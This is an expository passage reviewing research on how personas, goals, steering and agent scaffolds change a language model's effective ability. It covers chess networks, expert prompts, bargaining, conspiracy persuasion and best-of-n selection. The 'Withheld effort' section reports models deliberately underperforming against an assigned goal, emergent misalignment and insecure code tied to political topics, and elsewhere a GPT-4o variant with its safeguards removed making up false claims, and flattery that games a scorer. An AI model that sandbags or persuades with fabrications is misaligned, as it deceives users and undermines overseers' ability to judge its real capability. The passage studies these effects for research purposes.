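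Adam Karvonen found early evidence for the second case in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a small language model on the written moves of chess games, without giving it the players' ratings, and found that its internal numbers contained an estimate of the players' skill. He subtracted the average pattern for weak players from the average for strong ones to get a skill vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers during play raised its win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. The weights did not change, so the model could already play at the stronger level and had been predicting weaker players.

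*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined the question in more detail with Maia-2, a network that predicts how chess players at a given rating will move. Maia-2 has 11 skill settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers collected over a million positions in which the network blunders seriously at the lowest setting, then switches to the best move at some higher setting and stays with it. They could then vary the character while holding the board and the weights fixed.

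They listed 172 chess concepts that a program can check exactly, such as whether an enemy piece threatens the queen. For each concept they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read it from the network's internal numbers. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and the accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 settings. A probe trained at one setting also worked at the others. The network therefore encodes a threat to the queen about as clearly when it simulates a beginner as when it simulates an expert.

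The researchers also retrained the output layer, because a probe alone cannot show that the network could use the information. This layer turns the final internal numbers into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the weights. They left everything before it unchanged and trained it to choose the move that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting.

| Skill setting | Best move chosen, original network | After retraining the output layer |
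|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

The retrained layer had seen examples from every setting, so it might have learned from them how to use the beginner's internal numbers. The researchers checked this by training it on the highest setting alone. It still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest settings, so most of the information needed for expert play was present in the beginner too.

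A gentler experiment amplified the internal features associated with the relevant concept, without retraining the network. This raised accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%.

The simulated beginner therefore plays below Maia-2's full strength, though not intentionally, because Maia-2 only reproduces the mistakes that beginners make. The finding fits janus's claim that the model's power sets a maximum on a character's power but no minimum.

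Jiao and colleagues achieved the jump to 82.8% by training a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts and testing it on positions where that concept mattered. On positions about other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original. To use these layers in a game, someone would first have to know which concept the position depended on. The experiment recovered many particular decisions but did not make the beginner a stronger player overall.

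The choice of positions also favours the result. Maia-2 solves every position in the set at its highest setting, so the experiment doesn't test moves that no setting finds. The concepts describe the current board, but beginners may lose more through failing to look several moves ahead. Maia-2 is also a small network whose two transformer blocks both receive the rating as a direct input. A large language model that reads "you are a beginner" could produce weak play by some other mechanism.

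### Expert prompts for language models

Chess is a poor test of expert prompts because most general language models play it badly. In ChessArena, a 2025 competition that Badanin cites, no language model beat a network that imitates 1100-rated players. Researchers mostly test expert prompts on questions with known answers instead.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. The 21,575 questions came from 27 tasks, including competition mathematics, law, physics and logic puzzles. Each model answered with no role, with an expert role such as "you are an expert in biology", and with other descriptions. The software always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison.

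Expert roles improved accuracy on some tasks and made no significant difference on most, though results varied with the model and the kind of expert. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B in the role of an expert in the question's subfield, which was more accurate on 37% of the tasks and less accurate on none. The worst came from Gemma-2-27B in the role of a very narrow expert, which was less accurate on 22% of the tasks and more accurate on 11%. On average, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with each step in specialisation from a broad field to a narrow topic.

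Irrelevant details sometimes had a larger effect. The researchers gave the models a name or a favourite colour. On many tasks, the worst of these characters was significantly less accurate than the same model with no role, in some cases by almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the effect of a typical one, because some variation would occur anyway, but averages over all the names and colours also showed a small loss. Giving a simulated plotter a name could therefore lower its performance for reasons unrelated to plotting.

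Multiple-choice questions may miss much of what an expert role changes, such as which problems an answer covers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used longer tasks taken from real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They rewrote each request in two versions that differed only in the role. Eight models responded in conversations of three to five turns with a simulated user. Another language model graded the answers against the same checklist for both versions. A program separately checked whether the answers followed explicit instructions, such as to avoid commas or write exactly eight sentences.

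The table shows the change that a role produced, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Depth of expert content | Complete, usable procedure | Explicit instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
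| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

In one example, the model was asked for a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, it described a generic prediction method, but when the request included the words "as a data scientist", it dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and warned that the usual treatment with fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury.

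The gains in depth are probably real, at least for the models where they are large. They remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length, and judges from three other model families also found them. Three people who graded 100 pairs of answers agreed with the main judge about as well as they agreed with one another. But the judges disagreed about whether a role made the answers more correct, and nobody checked the claims against outside sources, so an answer that scored well for expert depth could still be wrong.

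The loss in following instructions is firmer evidence, because a program measured it and it appeared in all eight models. Adjusting for answer length left the loss almost unchanged, so longer answers do not explain it. Assigning a role reduced compliance most for instructions about the answer's content and much less for those about its outer format. A character who must satisfy an exact specification could therefore become less effective when the prompt makes him an expert.

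Whether an expert prompt adds power depends on what counts as success. Ji and colleagues review earlier studies that found small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice accuracy. They also review a 2026 study in which expert roles helped with tasks that depend on alignment training but worsened factual recall. None of these effects is comparable to the gain from adding search to Allie or from letting a model write out its reasoning in mathematics.

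### Simulated novices

A short description of a character often changes a language model's answers very little. This is true even for novices, which a model might be expected to play easily because doing worse requires no additional ability. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models answer questions as characters with six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate. The largest Llama and Gemma models usually answered more questions correctly as better-educated characters. But averaged over all the models, each additional level raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

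If every step has this effect, the graduate scores 3.5 points higher than the uneducated character five steps below. A correct answer to a ten-option question is worth 3.3 bits over random guessing, so the gap is about 0.12 bits per question. Real people with such different schooling would differ far more on university-level engineering or law, whereas the character labeled uneducated keeps most of the graduate's knowledge.

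Jiao and colleagues describe the same problem in research on simulated students, which teachers could use to try out exam questions. These students may keep an expert's reasoning, or give an answer that sounds like a novice's but draws on knowledge a novice would lack. A convincing novice has to make the mistakes a person at that level would make, rather than random ones, and still answer the easier questions correctly.

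Showing the model a competent answer first makes the role even weaker. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had the models answer without a role, then revise that answer in character. For the two models with at least 70 billion weights, this reduced the harm from irrelevant names and colours. But it also tended to reduce the differences between educated and uneducated characters, probably because the models stayed close to their first answer.

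Training can produce much better imitations of novices than these prompts do. Allie was trained on the mistakes of weak players, and it scored close to 50% against people rated 1100. The request had no effect on the network in *CHSM8*, whose descriptions came without such examples. Most language models fall between the two, because ordinary text contains many errors but rarely states the writer's skill.

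### Reasoning in other roles

If reinforcement learning ties reasoning skill to the Assistant character, a model should reason worse when it plays a minister or a shepherd than when it plays the Assistant with the same number of tokens.

Problem-solving ability seems to carry over well to characters whose expertise doesn't fit the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked characters who were experts in history, law or psychology to solve mathematics problems. Across all tasks, each step closer to the right field, from unrelated to related to exact, added only 0.2 percentage points, so the historian character was nearly as good at mathematics as the mathematician character. This agrees with the Maia-2 finding that changing the character leaves most of the model's knowledge in place.

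A less interesting explanation is that the models hardly adopted the roles. "You are an expert in law" is a thin description, and a model that has learned to answer as the Assistant may keep doing so. The weak effect of the novice roles also suggests this. All nine models also date from 2024, before developers commonly used reinforcement learning to train long chains of thought.

The newer models in the study by Ji and colleagues changed their behaviour more, and every model was worse at following explicit instructions, a skill taught in post-training, when it played a role. The roles may have weakened the skill itself or changed what the character treated as important, as when a cardiologist adds clinical detail at the expense of the requested format. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

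Roles also have mixed effects on reasoning problems. In a 2025 study that Ji and colleagues cite, Kim, Yang and Jung compared answers given in a role with neutral answers to the same problems. The role helped with some problems and hurt with others, so choosing between the two answers for each problem raised accuracy. A role can therefore change many results for better or worse even when its average effect is near zero.

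A cleaner experiment would have a model trained by reinforcement learning solve the same problems as the Assistant and then as a fully described character, with the number of reasoning tokens fixed so that a character who says little is not at a disadvantage. The description would also need enough detail for judges to recognise the character in the reasoning. Otherwise, equal scores could mean that the Assistant solved the problems and the character only stated the answers.

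## Experiments that change what the character wants

Asking for a stronger or weaker character does not change the character's goal. To test whether the goal affects a character's power, an experimenter has to keep the model, the software and the requested skill the same and change only what the character wants. Few researchers have done this deliberately, and most of the evidence comes from work on bargaining, persuasion and role-play that had other aims.

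### A mirror-image test

Suppose the king's stable is selling a horse. The seller won't accept less than 80 crowns, and the buyer won't pay more than 120. In half of the runs, a language model plays the stable master, who wants the highest possible price, and a simple program plays the buyer. In the other half, the same model plays a buyer who wants the lowest possible price, and the program plays the seller. The model has the same weights, scaffold and token budget in every run.

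The program's behavior must also be mirrored. If it opens at 85 crowns as a buyer, it must open at 115 as a seller. If it raises its offer by 3 crowns after a polite message, it must lower its asking price by 3 after an equally polite one. Every price p in one game then corresponds to 200 − p in the other, so the two characters face equivalent problems.

The gain to be divided is 40 crowns, and a final price p splits it as follows:

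seller's share = (p − 80) / 40

buyer's share = (120 − p) / 40

If the model sells at 110 as the stable master and buys at 95 as the buyer, it gets 75% of the gain in the first role and 62.5% in the second. Measuring the result in bits requires a baseline, such as the assumption that bargaining without a goal would end at any price from 80 to 120 with equal probability. Under that assumption, the chance of a price of 110 or more is 1/4, which scores 2 bits, and the chance of a price of 95 or less is 3/8, which scores about 1.4 bits.

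Two games are weak evidence. If the shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two 10-game averages has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 12.5 points could easily be due to chance. With 200 games in each average, the standard error is 2 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

### What can spoil the comparison

Buying and selling may not be equally hard, even with mirrored numbers. A 10% cut from 120 crowns is 12 crowns, but a 10% rise from 80 is only 8, so a character who thinks in percentages concedes faster as a seller than as a buyer. Testing several models helps to detect this. If they all do better as sellers, the game may be easier for sellers, but if some do better as buyers, the game cannot be the whole explanation.

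One of the goals may also be rarer in the training data. People have probably written more advice on haggling over the price of a car than on resisting a haggler. Any resulting difference in power would be real, but it would reflect the training data on each role. The experimenter could reword the task so that neither role is common in that data, for example by asking one clerk to raise a number in a ledger and another to lower it.

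Refusal matters most when one goal is harmful. A model might forge a letter for the loyalist but not for the plotter. Counting refusals as failures then mixes willingness with skill, so the experimenter should report both how often the model tried and how well it did when it tried. Leaving out the refusals can also mislead, because the remaining cases may be easier.

Finally, when a person or another model decides who succeeded, that judge may favour one side before hearing the arguments. A program that records a price doesn't have this problem.

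No published study appears to meet the whole standard. Some come close on particular points, mainly in persuasion and bargaining.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

The nearest equivalent is a set of four experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, so the goals were opposite but the weights were the same and the participants were similar.

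The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the model argued for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first row, the two effects differ by about 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 4, so neither goal had a large advantage. Claude did better arguing for the theories and Gemini did better arguing against them, so one goal being harder than the other cannot explain both results. But each of these figures comes from only about 160 people, so chance may account for part of the difference.

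The two characters had similar effects on average, but they achieved them differently. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so the character who argued for them had less real evidence and made more of it up. With the safeguards removed, 26.5% of the checked claims for the theories were false, compared with 11.8% of those against.

The model had relied on inaccurate arguments to promote the theories. When it was instructed to use accurate ones, the effect of arguing for the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the effect of arguing against them hardly changed. Part of the fall came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, which lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. For the overall average to be 4.6, the other conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. By this rough calculation, weaker arguments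 caused about 4 of the 7 lost points, and failure to argue the assigned side caused the other 3.

A character's power also depends on the outcome it wants. With the safeguards removed, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post and said how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theories reduced the share of people who would publish a supportive post by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for them raised it by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they publish than about what they believe. If so, the same model has less power when its character wants people to post a conspiracy theory than when it wants them to believe one.

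A judge's opinions can also make the goal appear to have an effect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side four models usually took on 145 questions that have no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate them. In one form of the debate, every model argued both sides of every question, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner. All four debaters were more persuasive on the side they usually took.

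The judge's bias is a more likely explanation for this result than a character being weaker when its assigned goal conflicts with the model's opinions. Across repeated trials of the same question, the judge chose the same side about 78% to 86% of the time, even though different models argued for it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, perhaps because of similar training, it would have favoured those sides anyway. Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that the same model had made for each side, without revealing that model's opinion. GPT-5 rated the arguments against that opinion as clearer and more relevant, though it may have had biases of its own.

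### Buyers and sellers

Bargaining has a more objective outcome, and models usually agree to do it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 models bargain over a single price as buyers or sellers. Their opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a friendly, neutral or aggressive stance. The program followed the same rules whichever model it faced. A model's score was its share of the gain, counting a failed deal as zero:

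average share = rate of agreement × average share in completed deals.

The strongest models reached a deal almost every time one was possible, but they got different shares of the gain. By the formula, those differences must have come mainly from the prices they agreed on. Comparing one model's share as a buyer with its share as a seller comes close to the mirror-image test if the program is equally tough in both roles.

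Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that models from different companies do better in different roles. They had nine models from three companies conduct 9,840 negotiations over how much a buyer would order and what the buyer would pay. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer's share of the gain averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models.

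The buyer had an advantage because it knew the demand for the goods and the seller did not. But every model played the same game, so this advantage alone cannot explain a difference of 30 percentage points between companies. The models must have handled the two roles differently. In negotiations against other companies' models, the most capable Qwen model received only 27% of the gain as a seller, while Google's model received 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

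This is the best evidence that a model's power can depend on which of two opposed goals it pursues. It is harder to tell whether the Qwen seller couldn't find a better offer or conceded too easily. A rule change gives some evidence on this question for another model, GPT-5-mini. When it bargained against itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% once the two sides could exchange only numbers. The buyer could evidently make good offers, so something about the conversation had favoured the seller.

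Other bargaining tests show why a small gap between roles can be hard to interpret. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), prices often ended at one extreme of the acceptable range, and the models largely ignored which side had the stronger position. A character who already gets the whole gain can't show that he could have got more. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that replacing the seller's model changed prices more than replacing the buyer's. If skill matters more for sellers, a weak model might do equally well in both roles while a strong model does better as a seller.

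### Personality

A personality is different from a goal, since a shy minister and a sociable one may both want the throne, but it could affect how well a character pursues the goal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a model's personality by altering the activity of its neurons, the individual units in the network's layers, rather than its prompt or weights. They looked for neurons whose activity differed between text that strongly expressed a trait and text that expressed its opposite. The traits were openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. While the model answered questions, the researchers strengthened the neurons for one end of a trait and suppressed those for the other.

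Each trait had a high and a low setting. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, all ten settings lowered accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Low extraversion lowered it by an average of 39.5 percentage points. All ten raised scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 points.

If calm and anxious characters both reason worse and follow instructions better, much of the effect probably comes from disturbing the network rather than from personality. Making equally strong changes to randomly chosen neurons would help separate the two. The differences between opposite settings are better evidence that personality itself has an effect. Averaged over all the models and tests, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness, and high extraversion scored 10.4 points above low extraversion.

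Chen and colleagues also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. On BBH and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, steering had the largest effect at 7 billion weights and a much smaller one at 14 billion, where it was close to random noise. The effect on following instructions stayed large at every size. Reasoning may therefore depend less on the character as models grow, but the only evidence for this is the largest model. The same steering may also disturb a larger network less, which would make its reasoning appear more stable than it is.

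*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested 50 characters in PERIL, a game of world conquest similar to Risk. The characters included a geopolitical strategist, a genealogist and a child laughing at a street performer. All had the same mission, to occupy every region on the map. Before each game, the language model set priorities for the character, such as how strongly to prefer attacking a smaller army. A program then chose moves at random, weighted by those priorities.

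The researchers either asked the model to set the priorities directly, in character, or had it answer a personality questionnaire in character and converted the answers into priorities. When the priorities came from the questionnaire, characters whose descriptions suggested strategic thinking tended to do better (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs with GPT-4o). When the model set the priorities directly, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05.

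In one run with the questionnaire, the strategist came first with a rating of 28.08 and the child last with 18.64. Under the rating system's usual settings, and ignoring the uncertainty in each rating, the strategist would beat the child about 95% of the time. But the rankings were unreliable. The correlation between the two questionnaire runs was only 0.28, and a person with a fear of throwing things away came fifth in the first run. The experiments suggest that a personality in a prompt may have little effect unless the scaffold translates it into decisions. PERIL can also assign different missions to different players, which would allow something close to a mirror-image test, but Licato and colleagues did not use this feature.

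A character's identity can lower a model's performance even when that identity is irrelevant to the task. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests when it answered as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. The model was capable of the higher score, so the drop came from acting on a stereotype.

### Villains and partisans

A villain who succeeds at his goal and a villain whom readers find convincing are different things, and studies of role-play mostly measure the second. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked current models to play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model listed every inconsistency with the character's described traits and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

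S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the total severity of the inconsistencies, M the severity of the worst one and T the number of times the character speaks.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop is between good characters with flaws and selfish ones. The whole gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, about the deduction for one extra minor inconsistency per character, and written reasoning did not close it.

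Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. The explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models rather than the same model before and after safety training. Their results for separate traits only partly support this explanation, because loyal paragons lost slightly more points per inconsistency than cruel villains, although loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training.

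One example shows that portraying a character faithfully can differ from getting her what she wants. Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 had her insult him openly and give away the location of a valuable key. Both actions are out of character and make her less likely to get in. But in the original story Erawan turns her away, so a model that had her talk her way into the tower might have lost points for making him too trusting. The test is therefore some evidence that models write clumsy schemers, but it doesn't measure how often a schemer would get what he wanted from someone outside the story.

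Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether one likes the conclusion. Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models assigned political characters can show it. Some of these characters were up to 90% more likely to interpret data on gun control correctly when the correct conclusion suited their politics. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that models without an assigned character did not reproduce the human pattern.

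The arithmetic is the same whichever conclusion the data support, so the partisan character's loyalties affected how well he used the model's ability. But he may not share the researcher's goal of accuracy. If he wants his side to look right, misreading an inconvenient table may help him, and a model that made him misread it would also be portraying him faithfully. To find out how powerful he is, an experimenter would have to measure how many people he persuades.

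### Withheld effort

A character can withhold effort without intending to. Refusal is the most visible form of withheld effort. Costello and colleagues also instructed GPT-5.2 to argue for the conspiracy theories. It did so in only 21.4% of those conversations, argued against the theories in 62.5%, and refused to take part in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average, although the assigned goal was to raise it.

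The character's power in such a result is in one sense negative, since its conversations moved people away from the goal. But the result is very weak evidence of how persuasive the model would have been if it had complied. The other three models in that experiment complied 88% to 97% of the time and moved belief strongly in both directions.

Some models can also hold back without refusing. In 2024, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reported that several models deliberately did poorly on arithmetic questions when a high score would have worked against the goal they had been given. A general language model has often learned what a request to play badly means, unlike the chess network whose play didn't change when it received one.

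Performance can also depend on details irrelevant to the task. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. CrowdStrike suggested this could be an unintended effect of training. A poor result can therefore look like sabotage even when no person, and perhaps no character, decided to do worse.

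Emergent misalignment seems to offer a test in the other direction. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, could make it express hostile aims in unrelated conversations. An experimenter could compare the model's scores in mathematics or programming before and after this training. But the training changes the weights as well as the character, and it may directly teach worse programming. To make the comparison fairer, the experimenter could give a second copy the same amount of training on harmless examples, then test both copies on subjects that neither set covered.

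### Measuring how fully a character uses its ability

To separate unwillingness from inability, an experimenter needs an estimate of what the model could do. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has. They first test the abilities that a task needs one at a time, and work out how well a model that used them fully would do. In simplified form, the measure is

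goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (expected score with full use − random score).

Suppose a character has to find the tallest of several towers from unreliable measurements. Choosing at random scores 20. Judging by separate tests of how accurately the model measures and compares, it could score 80 if it took as many measurements as were useful. If it takes only a few and scores 65, its goal-directedness is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.75. A weaker model that could score at most 50, and did, would have a goal-directedness of 1.

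Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most did not use their abilities fully. Prompts meant to motivate the models changed the results only moderately. A model can therefore fall short of its ability even with an ordinary goal. One poor performance by a plotter does not show that plotting caused it, so the loyalist needs to be given the same test for comparison.

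The measure depends on the estimate of ability. If combining several skills is difficult, a model may fail at the whole task despite trying its best, and its goal-directedness will look too low. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about behavioural tests in general, since constant failure may mean a lack of skill rather than a lack of a goal. The researchers therefore tested an agent's basic abilities first and also looked for information about the goal in its internal representations. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes in the environment that didn't make the task harder, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected it.

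Both methods assume that the experimenter knows the goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead define goal-directedness by whether an agent's behaviour is nearly optimal for simple goals that reward only a few outcomes. They tested this definition mainly in small artificial environments. A version that worked for language models would be useful when a character may not be pursuing its stated goal.

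### Ability, use and persistence

A goal could reduce a character's power by making some of the model's ability unavailable, by leading the character to use less of that ability, or by making the character give up sooner.

There is little evidence for the first. The steering experiments come closest, because internal changes to the smaller models greatly lowered their reasoning scores. But those changes targeted personality rather than goals, and they may simply have damaged the computation. In the other experiments, the model usually performed well under a different prompt, as did the strong model that played chess badly when simulating a weak player. The Qwen seller is a possible exception, since nobody has shown that a better prompt would make it bargain as well as the buyer.

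There is much stronger evidence that models sometimes fail to use their skill for a character's goal than that the goal changes how skilled they are. GPT-5.2 argued skilfully against conspiracy theories when it was supposed to argue for them, and ChatGPT-3.5 failed questions as one character that it could answer as another. These effects can be larger than any difference in skill that the same experiments found between opposed goals. They also vary greatly between models, which suggests that they depend more on how developers train a model than on the goal alone.

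Persistence could matter just as much. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 10% chance of success. A character who tries 5 times has a 41% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.9⁵), while an equally skilled one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the most capable models bargained for an average of 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, and together secured more of the available gain. Because this comparison is between models, it doesn't show that one goal makes a character more patient than another.

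Most of these experiments were too short to detect such a difference. Carro and colleagues, for example, gave each debater three turns of about 200 words. A token budget only limits how much a character can write, so the stable master and the buyer could have the same budget and still stop at different points. An experimenter could run the mirror-image test twice, once letting each character stop when it chose and once making both continue for the same number of turns. A gap that appeared only in the first version would come from a difference in persistence.

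## Tests of memory, tools and agent scaffolds

An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it act, see the result and act again. The scaffold sets how many times the model runs, so it also affects how long a character keeps trying. Researchers can keep the weights fixed, change only the scaffold and measure what the character gains or loses.

### One cycle of an agent loop

Suppose the king asks a minister why the palace spent 4,000 crowns more on grain this year. The minister is a character in an agent product, and the palace's ledgers are files on a computer. The software repeats the same cycle until the minister answers or runs out of tokens.

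The cycle begins with an observation, in this case a list of the files in the ledger folder. Without observations, the minister would know only what is in the weights and the king's request. But an observation can mislead him. If the software lists only the first 100 of 300 files, he may conclude that the other 200 don't exist.

The software then assembles a prompt from the description of the minister, the king's request, the minister's earlier notes and the new observation. A scaffold lets the model work through an archive too large for its context window, one piece at a time. If the software leaves out something the minister needs to know about the case, even the goal, he won't know it.

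Next, the model writes out its reasoning, which lifts the limit on serial depth. Writing out a plan can also make a character stick with a bad idea. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents on long tasks, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach.

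The reasoning ends in a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the software carries out. The minister can have a program add up all 300 ledgers, which gives him exact arithmetic, or send a letter to the miller, which affects someone outside the text. His mistakes can now use up resources he cannot recover. In one of METR's tasks, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 wasted most of its queries by making them through a script that did not print the answers.

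The call returns text that, unlike the minister's own opinion, can prove him wrong. He still has to interpret it properly. If his program skipped files with misspelt names, it returns a total that looks exact but is too low.

Finally, the model writes a note, such as "spring ledgers match, the gap begins in June", and the software stores it for later cycles. Notes carry conclusions beyond the context window. Schuurmans showed that with unlimited storage, a loop like this can in principle carry out any computation. But later cycles often include the note without the evidence behind it. If the gap really began in May, the minister may search the wrong ledgers for the rest of the task.

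The loop makes a character stronger only if it corrects enough of the errors it adds. Suppose 2% of cycles contain a mistake that would ruin the inquiry. Without correction, the minister gets through 50 cycles with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose later results expose nine in ten of these mistakes in time to repair them, which is recovery from disturbance in Flint's sense. The probability then rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%.

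### Choosing the best of several attempts

A scaffold can also generate several attempts and keep the best, a method called best-of-n selection. Suppose the software has the minister write 16 drafts of a letter to the miller and sends the best one. If only one draft in 16 would be at least as good as the letter sent, that letter scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits against a baseline of single drafts. The average over many such selections is about 4.9 bits, because the best draft is sometimes much rarer than one in 16.

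Another way to measure selection is to compare the whole range of letters the software might send with the range the model might write. Let u be the share of drafts that a given draft beats, so that u is close to 1 for the very best. If there are no ties, selection multiplies the probability of that draft by

n × uⁿ⁻¹,

because the draft has n chances to appear and the other n − 1 must all be worse. With 16 drafts, the best possible letter becomes 16 times as likely. A letter that beats 90% of the others becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and a middling one becomes 2,048 times less likely.

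The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the letters that the software actually sends. It comes to

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 16 is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the result is 2.65 bits. Ties between drafts make it smaller.

The 4 bits measure how rare one good letter is, while the 2.65 bits measure how much the system's behaviour has changed overall. A program that sent only letters from the top sixteenth would change the distribution by exactly 4 bits. Best-of-16 selection changes it by less, because about 36% of the time none of the 16 drafts is in the top sixteenth and the software has to send a worse one.

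Selection also can't reliably produce a letter that the model hardly ever writes. It makes any given letter at most 16 times as likely, so a brilliant letter that the model would write once in a million tries still appears at most 16 times in a million. Doubling the number of drafts takes twice the compute and doubles that limit, which adds only one bit of optimization.

All of this assumes the scorer, the program or person who ranks the drafts, ranks them correctly. Suppose one draft in 100 contains flattery that makes the scorer give it top marks, but the miller always throws such letters away. With 16 drafts, the software sends a flattering letter about 15% of the time. With 1,024 drafts it almost always does, so choosing from more drafts now makes the minister less effective, even though his letters score higher.

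The scorer also determines whose goal the selection serves. If a loyal minister writes the drafts and the scorer ranks them by usefulness to the plotter, the software will send the loyal letter that helps the plotter most. Those bits of optimization come from the scaffold, and the minister may never know about them.

Before each action in METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. The software carries out only the top-rated action. In METR's simpler ReAct scaffold, the model takes one action, gets the result and repeats. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, but Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. Having a model rate its own proposals therefore doesn't reliably improve performance, although the strategy step may also have contributed to the difference.

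### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons.

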